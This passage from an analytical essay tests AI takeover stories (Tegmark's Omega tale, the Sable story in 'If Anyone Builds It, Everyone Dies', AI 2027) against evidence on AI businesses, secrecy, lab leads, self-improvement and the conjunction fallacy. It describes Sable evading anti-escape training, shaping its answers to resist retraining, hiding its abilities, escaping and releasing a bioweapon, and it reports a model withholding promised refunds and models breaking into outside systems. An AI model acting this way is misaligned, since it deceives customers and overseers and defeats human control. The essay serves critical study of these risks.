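Anthropic made this money by selling its AI openly to businesses, which could test it and paid to use it. Tegmark's team can't do that because it has to keep its AI secret. It has to sell things the AI makes instead, and the market for cartoons is much smaller than the whole market for intellectual work. Secrecy therefore costs the team most of its possible income, a loss the tale leaves out.

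### How AI systems do when they run a business

Researchers have also tested whether AI systems can earn money themselves. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in the spring of 2025. The model chose the stock, set prices, dealt with customers over the office chat system and asked people to do the physical work. In about a month, its net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. It sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked, and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

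A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools for tracking costs. The shop mostly stopped losing money, but the AI running it was still easy to fool. When the *Wall Street Journal* hosted a similar machine, reporters persuaded the AI to give away the machine's stock, including a PlayStation.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine. In the second version, the model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and restock. Its score is the money it has at the end. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026, both well below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy would make. Opus 4.6 made part of its profit by promising customers refunds and then not sending them.

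The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, is the closest match to the repaired version of the first step. It uses 240 real freelance projects in fields including animation, game development, architecture and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional about eleven hours and cost $200. AI agents received the same instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects.

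These scores come from models that much stronger ones have since replaced, so they are a lower bound on what AI can do in late 2026. They are also little evidence about a superintelligence, which by definition would be good at running a shop. They matter for the early part of the tale, when Prometheus is brilliant at programming and mediocre at most other things. Real models have had a similar profile, but for them reliably making money has been a separate problem from writing good code and has taken further work, while Prometheus solves it between Friday night and Sunday.

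### How many people have to keep quiet

The physicist David Robert Grimes made the best-known attempt to calculate how long a secret can last, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He assumed that each person who knows the secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, by accident or on purpose. With N people, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Treating exposures as random events that arrive at that rate, the chance that the secret is out after t years is

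L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets, using the number of people involved in each and the years until it came out. The secrets were the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee experiment (in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated), and flawed forensic work at the FBI. The surveillance case gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave a value about sixty times higher. At the lowest value, a secret can involve at most about 2,500 people if its chance of exposure over five years is to stay within 5%.

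Tegmark doesn't say how many people are in the Omega Team. If it has 50 members, the formula gives a chance of exposure over five years of about 0.1% with the low value and 6% with the high one. If 2,500 people come to know something damaging, the chance is 5% to 90%. The result depends heavily on which of the three cases the team resembles.

Critics found several faults in the model. Some of Grimes's original curves showed the probability of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again, and the journal published a correction. He also used data only from exposed secrets, and leaving out those that nobody has discovered makes secrets look more fragile than they are. But he made secrets look safer by counting all of the NSA's roughly 30,000 staff as knowing about the surveillance. The real number was surely much smaller, so each person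 who knew was more likely to talk than his lowest value implies. People also don't leak independently of one another. They talk when they are angry, frightened or proud, and a plan to take over the world would give them more reason to talk than most secrets do.

The tale does well on this test, because Tegmark keeps the number of insiders low. The screenwriters, data-centre staff and engineers don't know about Prometheus, so they can't reveal it. But many outsiders know something odd. The lawyers know that hundreds of supposedly unrelated firms have one owner, and the marketing staff in Yakutsk know that they have never met a film-maker. Somebody also has to pay the bribes and arrange the coups. Any of these people could give a journalist a reason to investigate, though none of them could expose the whole plan.

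### What the Manhattan Project kept secret, and from whom

Tegmark compares the team in his tale to the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Most of them knew only their own part of the work, and neither the American public nor the Axis powers found out about the bomb before Hiroshima. This is good evidence that a very large project can stay hidden for three years if its workers see only fragments of it.

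The Manhattan Project still had serious leaks. Security officers looked into more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper columnist wrote about a closed city of scientists in New Mexico. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and several others passed detailed designs to the Soviet Union. Stalin already knew about the bomb when President Truman hinted to him in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

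Even earlier, in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission and that the leading researchers had gone quiet. He guessed from this, without any spying, that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the general public but not from the Soviet Union, the rival that most wanted to know about it. The Omegas, the team in Tegmark's tale, would face the same problem, since they fear powerful governments. They also lack the wartime censorship, military police and government backing that protected the project. But their reputation as harmless dreamers gives them cover, so their silence would attract less attention than that of famous physicists.

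### What outsiders could see

Even if no insider talks, the project could be exposed by the visible traces it leaves. Ownership is the easiest of these to hide. In 2016 the Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million files from a single law firm, exposed more than 214,000 offshore companies, some of which had concealed their owners for decades. Since 2018, American banks have had to identify anyone who owns a quarter or more of a company that opens an account, but an owner can use stand-ins or a bank in another country. A separate American law would have required most companies to report their real owners to the government, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in 2025. A network of shell companies could plausibly stay hidden for several years, though a leak from one firm could expose it, as the Panama Papers exposed thousands of owners at once.

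Computing is harder to hide. Large data centres need land, building permits, grid connections and cooling equipment, and only a handful of suppliers sell advanced chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the power of the largest AI data centres from satellite photographs and public permits. The tale's use of solar power would make a centre even easier to spot. One that draws 100 megawatts day and night would need batteries and roughly 400 megawatts of panels, which cover about ten square kilometres. Outsiders could see the centre without knowing what it computes, and Tegmark relies on this. But they would ask who needs so much computing, and they could test the claim that the owner is an ordinary cloud company by trying to rent computing from it.

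The films would be the hardest thing to explain. An animated feature normally credits hundreds of people, who have colleagues, unions, old classmates and employment histories. Within months, a company with no known animators would be releasing more animation than any other studio and earning three times as much as Netflix. Disney would want to hire its artists, tax authorities would want to see its suppliers' invoices, and reporters would go to Tiruchchirappalli because nobody had interviewed anyone there. Tegmark's answer is to assume a "fairly successful disinformation campaign".

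### Models that the public hadn't heard of

AI companies do sometimes keep a strong model to themselves. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in late February 2026, about six weeks before the company announced it. The secret lasted until late March, when the magazine *Fortune* reported on the model after Anthropic accidentally left draft announcements where anyone could find them.

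In July 2026, as Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One of the models was an unreleased internal one. The public knew nothing about these break-ins for up to three months.

These secrets lasted for weeks or months, while the tale's secret has to last for years. They were also easier to keep, because the public already knew that Anthropic builds advanced AI, so it didn't have to hide the purpose of its chips, power bills and researchers. It only had to hide how good its newest model was and what the model had done.

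This suggests a better version of the plot, in which the Omega Team works inside a well-known AI company that sells a good model openly and keeps a much better one for itself. The sales would bring in more money than the cartoons and explain the data centres, and the company wouldn't need fake workers or film-makers in Yakutsk. But regulators, rivals and reporters would be watching it, and its advantage would depend on the hidden model being far ahead of everyone else's, which the tale assumes.

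### Verdicts

| Step in the tale | Verdict | Reason or repair |
|---|---|---|
| Money doubles every eight hours | Holds as arithmetic | The stated rates and sums agree |
| Customers can't tell that a machine did the work | Holds | Many crowd workers were using language models by 2023 |
| $1 million a day from Mechanical Turk | Fails as told, could be repaired | Freelance work over several months, with a lower target |
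| Thousands of invented workers | Fails under the 2026 rules | Real people could lend their names, but each would be another possible leak |
| $100 million a day from films within three months | Fails as told, could be repaired | Several years of growth, or open sales of AI |
| The inner team keeps quiet | Holds for a few years | A small group can do it, though a determined government might still find out |
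| Shell companies hide the owners | Holds for a few years | One leak from a law firm could expose the whole network |
| Nobody works out where the films and the computing come from | Fails as told, could be repaired | A known AI company that hides only its best model |

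## What does a takeover story assume rather than show?

Better arithmetic would fix the Omega Team's finances in Tegmark's story, but it wouldn't show that Prometheus could overtake its makers in a single day, as it does on the Friday. Tegmark assumes that step, and every takeover story has steps like it. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much anyone can learn from an imagined case, and one side has a practical method for finding the steps a writer has assumed.

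### Are thought experiments arguments in disguise?

Galileo needed only an imagined experiment to refute Aristotle's theory that heavy things fall faster than light ones. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, Galileo ties a musket ball to a cannonball. The pair weighs more than the cannonball alone, so it should fall faster. But the slower musket ball should also hold the cannonball back, making the pair fall more slowly, so the theory contradicts itself.

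In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher John Norton argues that thought experiments are ordinary arguments told as a picture or a story. He holds that thinking can only rearrange what people already know, so anything a thought experiment teaches about the world must come from its premises. The story may make the conclusion more persuasive, but it gives no further reason to believe it. Norton rewrites famous thought experiments as numbered premises, and says he has yet to find one in science that he can't rewrite this way.

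Rewriting matters because a vivid picture can hide a false premise. In *On Thought Experiments*, Norton (2004) describes a metal rod cut from a plate, so that it exactly fits the slot it leaves. The rod then flies towards the plate at an angle. According to special relativity, a moving object shrinks in the direction of its motion. Seen from the plate, the rod shrinks and slips through the slot, but seen from the rod, the slot shrinks and the rod can't fit. A reader might conclude from this contradiction that relativity is wrong. When Norton writes out the premises, they include an assumption that is easy to miss in the picture, that the rod and the slot stay parallel from both points of view. In relativity they don't, and with that corrected the rod goes through from either point of view.

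Other philosophers think imagining a case does more than this. Gendler (2004), in *Thought Experiments Rethought—and Reperceived*, argues that picturing a scene can produce a new belief in something like the way seeing does, and that this process, though fallible, is sometimes reliable enough to justify the belief. Gendler (2007), in *Philosophical thought experiments, intuitions, and cognitive equilibrium*, adds that a concrete case can trigger ways of thinking that an abstract description of the same content does not. Nancy Nersessian holds that readers build a mental model of the situation and run it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes her view, the story works like a user manual for building the model. Catherine Elgin compares fiction to a laboratory experiment because both pick out a feature of the world and make it easier to notice.

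Norton replies that people need some way to tell good pictures from bad ones. The rod and slot are easy to picture, but the picture is misleading. People expose the mistake by finding the false premise, which is how one checks an argument. His critics answer that he doesn't explain where the premises come from, and that someone may have to imagine the case before they can list them.

Both sides can be right about takeover stories. The player in the *AI 2027* war game who thought of using AI to build lie detectors was doing what Nersessian describes. A list of premises written beforehand would probably not have included that idea. But someone still has to state what such lie detectors would require, and check it, to decide whether they are likely.

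Readers can also usefully imagine only so much. The physicist Ernst Mach believed that thought experiments work because they draw on memories of past experience. Everyone has watched things fall, for example. Most people have also worked with colleagues who don't ask where the money comes from, so a reader's sense of how the Omega Team's employees would behave is some evidence. But nobody has experience with a superintelligence, so a reader's sense of what Prometheus could do by Sunday comes mostly from other stories.

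### The Omega tale as a list of premises

Rewritten in Norton's way, the tale looks like this.

1. A small team builds an AI system that can program AI systems, including better versions of itself. *Stipulated.* Tegmark doesn't explain how the team managed it.
2. Within days, the system goes from below human level to far above it, without much new data or hardware. *Stipulated*, with Good's argument about the intelligence explosion in the background.
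3. Its skill at programming AI carries over to everything else. *Partly argued for.* Tegmark says later in the book that a machine able to design AI could, given time and resources, make itself as capable as any other intelligence.
4. No rival is close behind. *Stipulated.*
5. The secret holds for years. *Argued for*, through the cover stories, shell companies and small circle of insiders.
6. Markets let the team grow. *Argued for*, with figures that are sometimes far too high.
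7. Politics doesn't stop the team. *Partly argued for.* Tegmark explains why the slogans would divide the opposition, but he also decides how every voter and politician reacts.
8. Therefore the team ends up in control of the world.

Tegmark puts most of his detail into money, secrecy and politics, which readers can compare with what they know. His premises about AI are far more doubtful, and he supports them much less. Readers who check the doubling times and find them correct may not notice that they have also accepted that a program can teach itself film-making in a weekend.

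The list also omits, for example, a weakness in the team's confinement, which stops software from escaping but lets persuasive films through. Readers are likely to notice this weakness only by following the plot. It would be worth fixing in a real confinement plan, and noticing it this way is a good example of what Gendler and Elgin think stories are for.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson challenged the premises about AI in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* (2017). ("Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in AI ability.) He says that both the tale and the book assume a single, fairly simple design for general intelligence that somebody could soon find. A system with this design would improve at thinking in general without first improving at particular jobs, and could then learn any job with modest data and hardware. They also assume that one small team finds the design and keeps it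 secret, and that nobody else is remotely close.

Hanson thinks this is unlike anything people have seen. Humans mostly learn specific skills and are bad at transferring them. Students, for example, struggle with an exam question that differs only slightly from the lecture they heard a month earlier. Technology has mostly improved gradually, and leading teams have usually been only modestly ahead. The closest precedent he can think of is early humans, who acquired general abilities to talk, reason and copy one another, and took roughly a million years to take over the planet.

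Hanson then looks for Tegmark's reasons and finds few. Tegmark suspects that there are simpler ways to build a thinking machine than the one evolution found. He points to a long historical trend towards coordination over larger distances. He also argues that a team whose system improved fast enough could stay ahead of everyone. Hanson accepts this last point, but it doesn't make such fast improvement any more likely.

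Tegmark wrote the book before Hanson reviewed it, so his answer has to come from the book itself. In passages Hanson quotes, Tegmark says there is "a major controversy" about whether a fast takeoff and a single winner are likely, and goes on to discuss slower takeoffs and worlds with several powers. His reply to people who have told him they are sure something won't happen is that it is "wise to be humble at this stage".

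This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the tale is impossible, but Hanson instead asks why anybody should give its premises much weight. The fact that nobody can rule them out isn't a reason to. Tegmark could say that a small chance of losing control of the world deserves a book, but then he needs to estimate how small the chance is. Humility also counts somewhat against Hanson, because the technologies in his historical record couldn't design their own successors.

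One reader of Hanson's review answered Good's argument with a parallel story about factories. In it, someone in the early industrial era imagines an "ultraproductive" factory that can make any economic good. Factories are themselves economic goods, so it can build another like itself, the two can build two more, and the first owner soon takes over the world. The definition is consistent, and factories did help to build more factories. But a factory that made everything for itself would lose to specialised ones that buy from each other, so the growth happened across the whole economy and no single owner took over.

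The factory story shows that Good's definition of a machine that can design better machines doesn't settle how one would come about, though it doesn't prove that AI will develop in the same way. If intelligence depends on one compact method, a single project could contain the whole loop of machines improving machines, but if it depends on thousands of small improvements by different people, the loop involves the entire industry. The conclusion depends on which is true, and there is now much more evidence on this question than there was in 2017.

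### How long a lead lasts

Tegmark's suspicion about simple designs has held up better than Hanson's review would suggest. In June 2017, two months before *Life 3.0* appeared, researchers at Google described the transformer, a fairly simple type of neural network that developers have since used for translation, programming, mathematics, images and much else. But the tale needs a lone owner and modest hardware as well as a general design. Google published the transformer, so every rival could use it, and it became powerful only with enormous amounts of data and computing.

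Leads among AI companies have been short. Other companies took about a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, OpenAI's GPT-5 led in August 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed it by November, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record in September 2026. On a separate index run by the company Artificial Analysis, Astra was tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on September 7, 2026. Three weeks later, Claude Opus 5.5 scored five points higher than they had.

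Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models anyone can download trailed the best model of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it put the average gap between Chinese models and the American frontier at seven months. In Tegmark's tale, the Omegas are still mostly selling films three to seven months after the launch, and they don't start to change anyone's politics for another year or more. A rival that far behind would have launched a comparable system by then.

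These figures may understate what a secret team could achieve. Epoch AI can score only the models it can access, and companies use their best ones internally first. Rivals also learn from each other's papers, products and former employees, and the Omegas would give them none of these. Most importantly, the significance of a lead of a few months depends on how fast the leader is moving. If one team's research suddenly went a hundred times faster, a three-month lead would soon equal 25 years of research at the old pace. So whether rivals matter depends largely on how much AI can speed up its own improvement.

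### Can AI speed up its own improvement?

AI companies report that AI already does some of their research and development. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that one of its systems can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

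These are the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The Capabilities Index doesn't show runaway progress either. Its top score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, without clearly speeding up. The gains from AI help could be too recent to show, or they could be offset by problems that keep getting harder.

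Whether such help turns into an explosion depends on how hard the next improvement is. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, the hardware stays the same, and the software's efficiency doubles r times whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. If r is 1, every doubling in efficiency takes as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each takes about 11% less time than the last, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.8, each takes about 19% longer, so progress keeps slowing.

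Even a runaway loop can be slow. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. From that starting pace, with r at 1.2, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would take about four years. To fit them into a single day, research would have to begin about 1,500 times faster than it went in the period the paper covers. Everything that happens on the Friday depends on such a speed, which Tegmark supplies in one sentence by saying that Prometheus does thousands of person-years of work in the time it takes to drink a Red Bull.

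Thinking faster may also not be enough, because researchers have to test their ideas on computers, which don't speed up when the researchers do. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies to estimate whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing. It can in one version of their model, but not in another that accounts for useful experiments getting bigger over time. On the present evidence, Prometheus's leap in a day looks very unlikely, but faster progress over several years is a real possibility.

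### The Sable story

Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a similar leap, which critics have argued about more than Tegmark's. A company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on a set of very hard mathematics problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 chips. Sable reasons mostly in long strings of numbers instead of words. It also has what Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law", meaning it gets smarter the more machines it runs on at once. The book compares this to 200,000 brains sharing their memories.

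Galvanic has used half a dozen tricks, which worked on earlier systems, to train the model not to think about escaping. During the long run, Sable develops a new way of thinking that the tricks don't catch, and decides it wants to get free. It knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, so it words them to preserve its new aims. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention.

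Galvanic then releases a smaller version to the public. Copies of it find one another, steal the full model, take cryptocurrency to pay for computers, and recruit people to help. Eventually Sable releases a virus that feels like a light cold but, a month later, gives people an average of twelve cancers. Desperate for treatments, governments and companies hand it huge amounts of computing and let AI do the jobs of people who are sick. Sable uses this to build a smarter version of itself that it can trust. It then no longer needs people, and everyone dies.

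Scott Alexander liked much of the book but thought that parallel scaling spoiled the story. As far as he knows, nothing like it exists. He doesn't find it especially implausible, but he objects to how it changes the plot. Many people who worry about AI expect lots of competing systems to improve gradually over years, with time to catch the early dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect one system to go from safe to dangerous before anybody notices, and parallel scaling moves the story from the first scenario to the second. Alexander argues that if they think the invention is likely, it is their main disagreement with everyone else and they should defend it at greater length. If they don't, he can't see why they included it, except to force the outcome they wanted.

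Newton used a spinning bucket of water to argue about the nature of space, and Norton points out that it makes no difference whether the bucket is wood or leather. A good thought experiment has some details that a writer can change freely and others that the conclusion depends on. Alexander is saying that the conclusion depends on parallel scaling, though the writers treat it as a detail they could change freely.

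### What the book's defenders reply

The book offers a partial defence. Galvanic's method is new in the same way that "all new methods every time" are new, so nobody knows beforehand what the trained model will be able to do. Developers do train large models with untried methods and find out afterwards what they can do. That gives some reason to expect a model's abilities to surprise its developers, though not necessarily by this much.

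The writers also say that the ending doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI ability. They have sketched a gradual version on the book's website, and they say in the book that they could have written about thousands of superhuman systems waiting for the right day. In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, Collier reports that Yudkowsky told her his arguments don't depend on AI improving suddenly. She disagrees. The book claims that humanity gets only one try at making a superintelligence safe, and she thinks this follows only if today's systems are too different from the dangerous one to teach us much. She expects more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it's fast.

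Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, answers her in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He says the writers deliberately kept Sable from improving itself very far until humanity had already lost, to show that the danger doesn't require an intelligence explosion. On the number of tries, he compares superintelligence to an asteroid that people have only one chance to deflect. Experience from earlier spaceflights would help, but a failure would still kill everyone. He argues that practice on weaker AI likewise helps without giving anyone a second attempt at the first system strong enough to win.

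Harms is right that if any system ever becomes strong enough to win, there will be a first one, however slowly it arrives. But how likely people are to get that one right depends on how much they learned from the systems before it, and Harms thinks a slow approach would help. He also answers a slightly different complaint from the one Alexander makes. Sable still gets clever enough in sixteen hours to defeat safeguards that had worked on every earlier model, even if it doesn't redesign itself into something godlike in chapter seven, and Galvanic never sees a slightly weaker Sable try the same thing and fail.

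### Taking out the invention

A direct way to find out whether a conclusion needs a particular detail is to change the detail and see whether the rest still follows. AI in Context, a video series from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has more or less tried this. It retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video and listed its changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the video, Sable has no parallel scaling; it runs as many separate copies, like current models, and reasons in ordinary text. AI in Context says this shows that a risky scenario doesn't necessarily need a major breakthrough in design, and that stronger versions of existing technology might be enough.

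This helps the book's case, but it isn't a clean test because AI in Context changed several things at once, partly to save time. The video also drops Sable's long-term memory and lets Sable retrain itself, whereas in the book Sable can only influence the training that Galvanic will do the next day. A model that can rewrite itself during a long run might change just as suddenly as one with parallel scaling, so the new ability could be a substitute for the old one.

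80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the reference list for the video, groups sources on the story's realism by the element they support. It has entries for models that resist being shut down, models that notice when someone is testing them, and models that scheme. Norton would recommend matching each step to its own evidence in this way. But the entry for a "single run that yielded huge progress" cites OpenAI's results with its o1 model. The retelling seems to have kept the leap but dropped one explanation for it.

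A better test would keep everything else in the book the same but let Sable improve a little each month. Galvanic would see earlier versions try to escape while they were still bad at it. A writer could still reach the same ending. Managers might explain the attempts away, a competitor might be close behind, or the training that stopped the clumsy attempts might teach the model to hide more skillful ones. Each is plausible, and each would need an argument that the present story doesn't need.

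### Do the defenders stand still?

*AI 2027* avoids the invention that bothered Alexander. Its AI systems get better over many months, and people hand them power for ordinary commercial and military reasons. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions a different premise in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario's worse ending, the AI quietly spreads biological weapons through major cities in 2030 and then sets them off. Buterin objects that the leading AI's abilities grow enormously in the years before the attack, while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely improves.

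He thinks this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scenario, in which medicine advances so far that cancer is curable by about the same time. People with such technology could also have air filters and ultraviolet lamps in most buildings, constant automatic testing for new infections, and vaccines made quickly and locally. He makes similar points about hacking and about manipulation, where an AI adviser on your own side could help you spot what another AI is trying to do. These defenses can be imperfect, as long as they make the AI's victory uncertain enough that attacking looks too risky.

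In the real world of 2026, one could fairly object that defences take years to install, while an attacker needs only one way in. The objection is weaker inside *AI 2027*, where robot factories multiply very quickly, because the robots could also install the filters.

The scenario does contain a better answer to Buterin's objection. By 2030 the people in that ending have no AI system that is really on their side. The American and Chinese systems are both misaligned and have made a deal with each other, and they design the medicines, run the networks and advise the governments. Filters and vaccines from these systems wouldn't be much protection. If even a few capable systems stayed loyal to the people using them, or if people installed good defences before the systems became so strong, Buterin's objection would hold. The disagreement about filters therefore depends mostly on whether every powerful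 AI system would be misaligned at once without anyone finding out, which *AI 2027* assumes in one of its endings and avoids in the other.

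## Why can added detail make a story more convincing but less likely?

A story can be unlikely even if every step in it is likely. This follows from the conjunction rule: two things together can never be more probable than either of them alone. Whenever an AI system escapes and then releases a virus, it has also escaped, so the longer description can't cover more possible futures than the shorter one. In symbols,

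P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and the last term is never more than 1.

Suppose a takeover story has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the steps before it have happened. The chance that the first two steps both happen is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance falls to about 41% for the first four steps and about 17% for all eight. A reader who finds every step likely might therefore overestimate the chance of the whole story.

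Each step's probability should be estimated assuming that all the steps before it have happened, because this can change the estimate a great deal. A government that has failed to notice a secret AI project for three years probably isn't looking very hard, so it is more likely than a typical government to miss the project in the fourth year.

This calculation should include only the steps needed for the ending. If the Omega Team had put its shell company in Novosibirsk instead of Yakutsk, it would still have taken over the world. That detail lowers the probability of the exact story but not of a takeover. Any long description of the future is very improbable word for word, even one that turns out to be true. Added detail can mislead readers into raising their estimates when they should lower them.

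### The forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed this by questioning 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, which was easy to picture because Poland was under martial law at the time.

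The forecasters' average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together, so they rated the longer story more than three times as likely as an event it includes. A question about American oil consumption showed a smaller effect in the same direction. The forecasters put the chance of a 30% drop at 0.22%, and the chance of that drop along with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%.

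Tversky and Kahneman think that people find it easier to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than to judge the chance that both would happen. A break would be quite likely after an invasion, which raises their estimate for the two together, even though the invasion itself is improbable.

No single forecaster in Istanbul broke the conjunction rule, because each saw only one version of the question. The people who read about Poland may have had a good reason to answer higher, if the question reminded them of a way a break could happen that the other group had overlooked. In that case, 0.14% was too low. The two sets of answers are inconsistent, but the experiment can't show which was further from the truth. Similarly, if someone's estimate of AI risk rises after reading *AI 2027*, the story may have misled them or shown them something they had missed.

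### Linda, Mr. P. and the missing motive

In other experiments, each participant saw both options. The best known is about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. The students seem to have judged how well each description fitted Linda instead of how many possibilities it covered.

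Expertise didn't help much. When practising physicians ranked how likely a patient was to have various symptoms, they put an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone in 91% of cases. Statistics courses did help when the comparison was obvious. Among graduate students who had taken several, 36% got a simple version of the Linda question wrong.

An experiment about motives is closer to how takeover stories work. Students read about Mr. P., a mild-mannered and secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked what the police might discover about him by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. The longer version can't be more likely, because it allows only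 one of the many reasons Mr. P. could have had for killing an employee. In other problems of this kind, Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to raise the estimate when the motive explains the act, seems fairly likely and isn't the first one a reader would think of.

Writers of takeover stories often supply motives like this. For example, Sable's wish to avoid attention explains why nobody notices how clever it has become, and most readers wouldn't have thought of it. The motive makes the story more coherent but adds a requirement, because Sable now has to be able to prove the Riemann hypothesis and decide to hide that it can.

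### How robust is the fallacy?

The size of the effect depends heavily on the wording. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of the students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because the first group includes it. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. When it also began by asking how many were over 55, only 11% did.

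Critics argue that many of the supposed mistakes come from reasonable readings of an odd question. People expect a question to contain only relevant information, so they may take "probable" to mean "believable given what you told me", or take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested some of these readings. In one version, they changed the shorter option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of participants still rated the longer one higher. In 2001 Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig, ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The effect disappeared under some wordings and remained under others, and the two men still disagreed about why.

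Other researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times, though often with lower error rates. The economists Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin reported in 2010 that 58% of people who answered alone and unpaid made the mistake. In groups of three who could discuss the question and were paid for a correct answer, about 10% did. So people can apply the rule when something prompts them to count cases or when someone else points it out. Someone who reads a novel-length scenario alone and then judges how likely it feels has neither kind of help.

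### Does imagining an event make it seem more likely?

Imagining an outcome may be enough to change how likely people think it is. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to expect an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's record. Asking people to explain the outcome as well made no further difference in either experiment.

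Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found in 1982 that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to think that event was more likely to happen to them. To test whether imagining also affects what people do, they told some householders in Arizona about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying those same benefits. When the cable company later offered them a subscription, about 47% of those who had imagined having cable signed up, compared with about 20% of the others.

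Imagining an outcome doesn't always make it seem more likely. Ariel Levi and John Pryor (1987) asked people to imagine the winner of a debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, and found that picturing the result alone didn't change their predictions, but thinking about reasons for it did. This conflicts with Carroll's finding that explanations added nothing. The disagreement may not matter much for takeover stories, because a good story gives readers both a picture of the outcome and reasons for it.

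Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In a later experiment that Cialdini helped to run, students read about a disease supposedly spreading on their campus. Students who imagined having the disease thought they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and low energy. But when the symptoms were vague, such as an inflamed liver, students who tried to imagine them thought the disease was less likely than students who only read about it did. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes a similar effect in mock jurors, who took the idea of a coincidental DNA match more seriously when they could easily think of other people who might match.

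If this carries over to AI, vividness doesn't always favour the pessimists. A virus that gives people cancer is horrible and easy to picture, but readers may dismiss a superintelligence that wins by means nobody has thought of simply because it is almost impossible to picture. Yudkowsky and Soares made Sable's campaign slow and comprehensible, which may correct for this but may also make readers too confident in that particular campaign. None of these experiments can distinguish the two effects.

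### Canada falls apart at 158%

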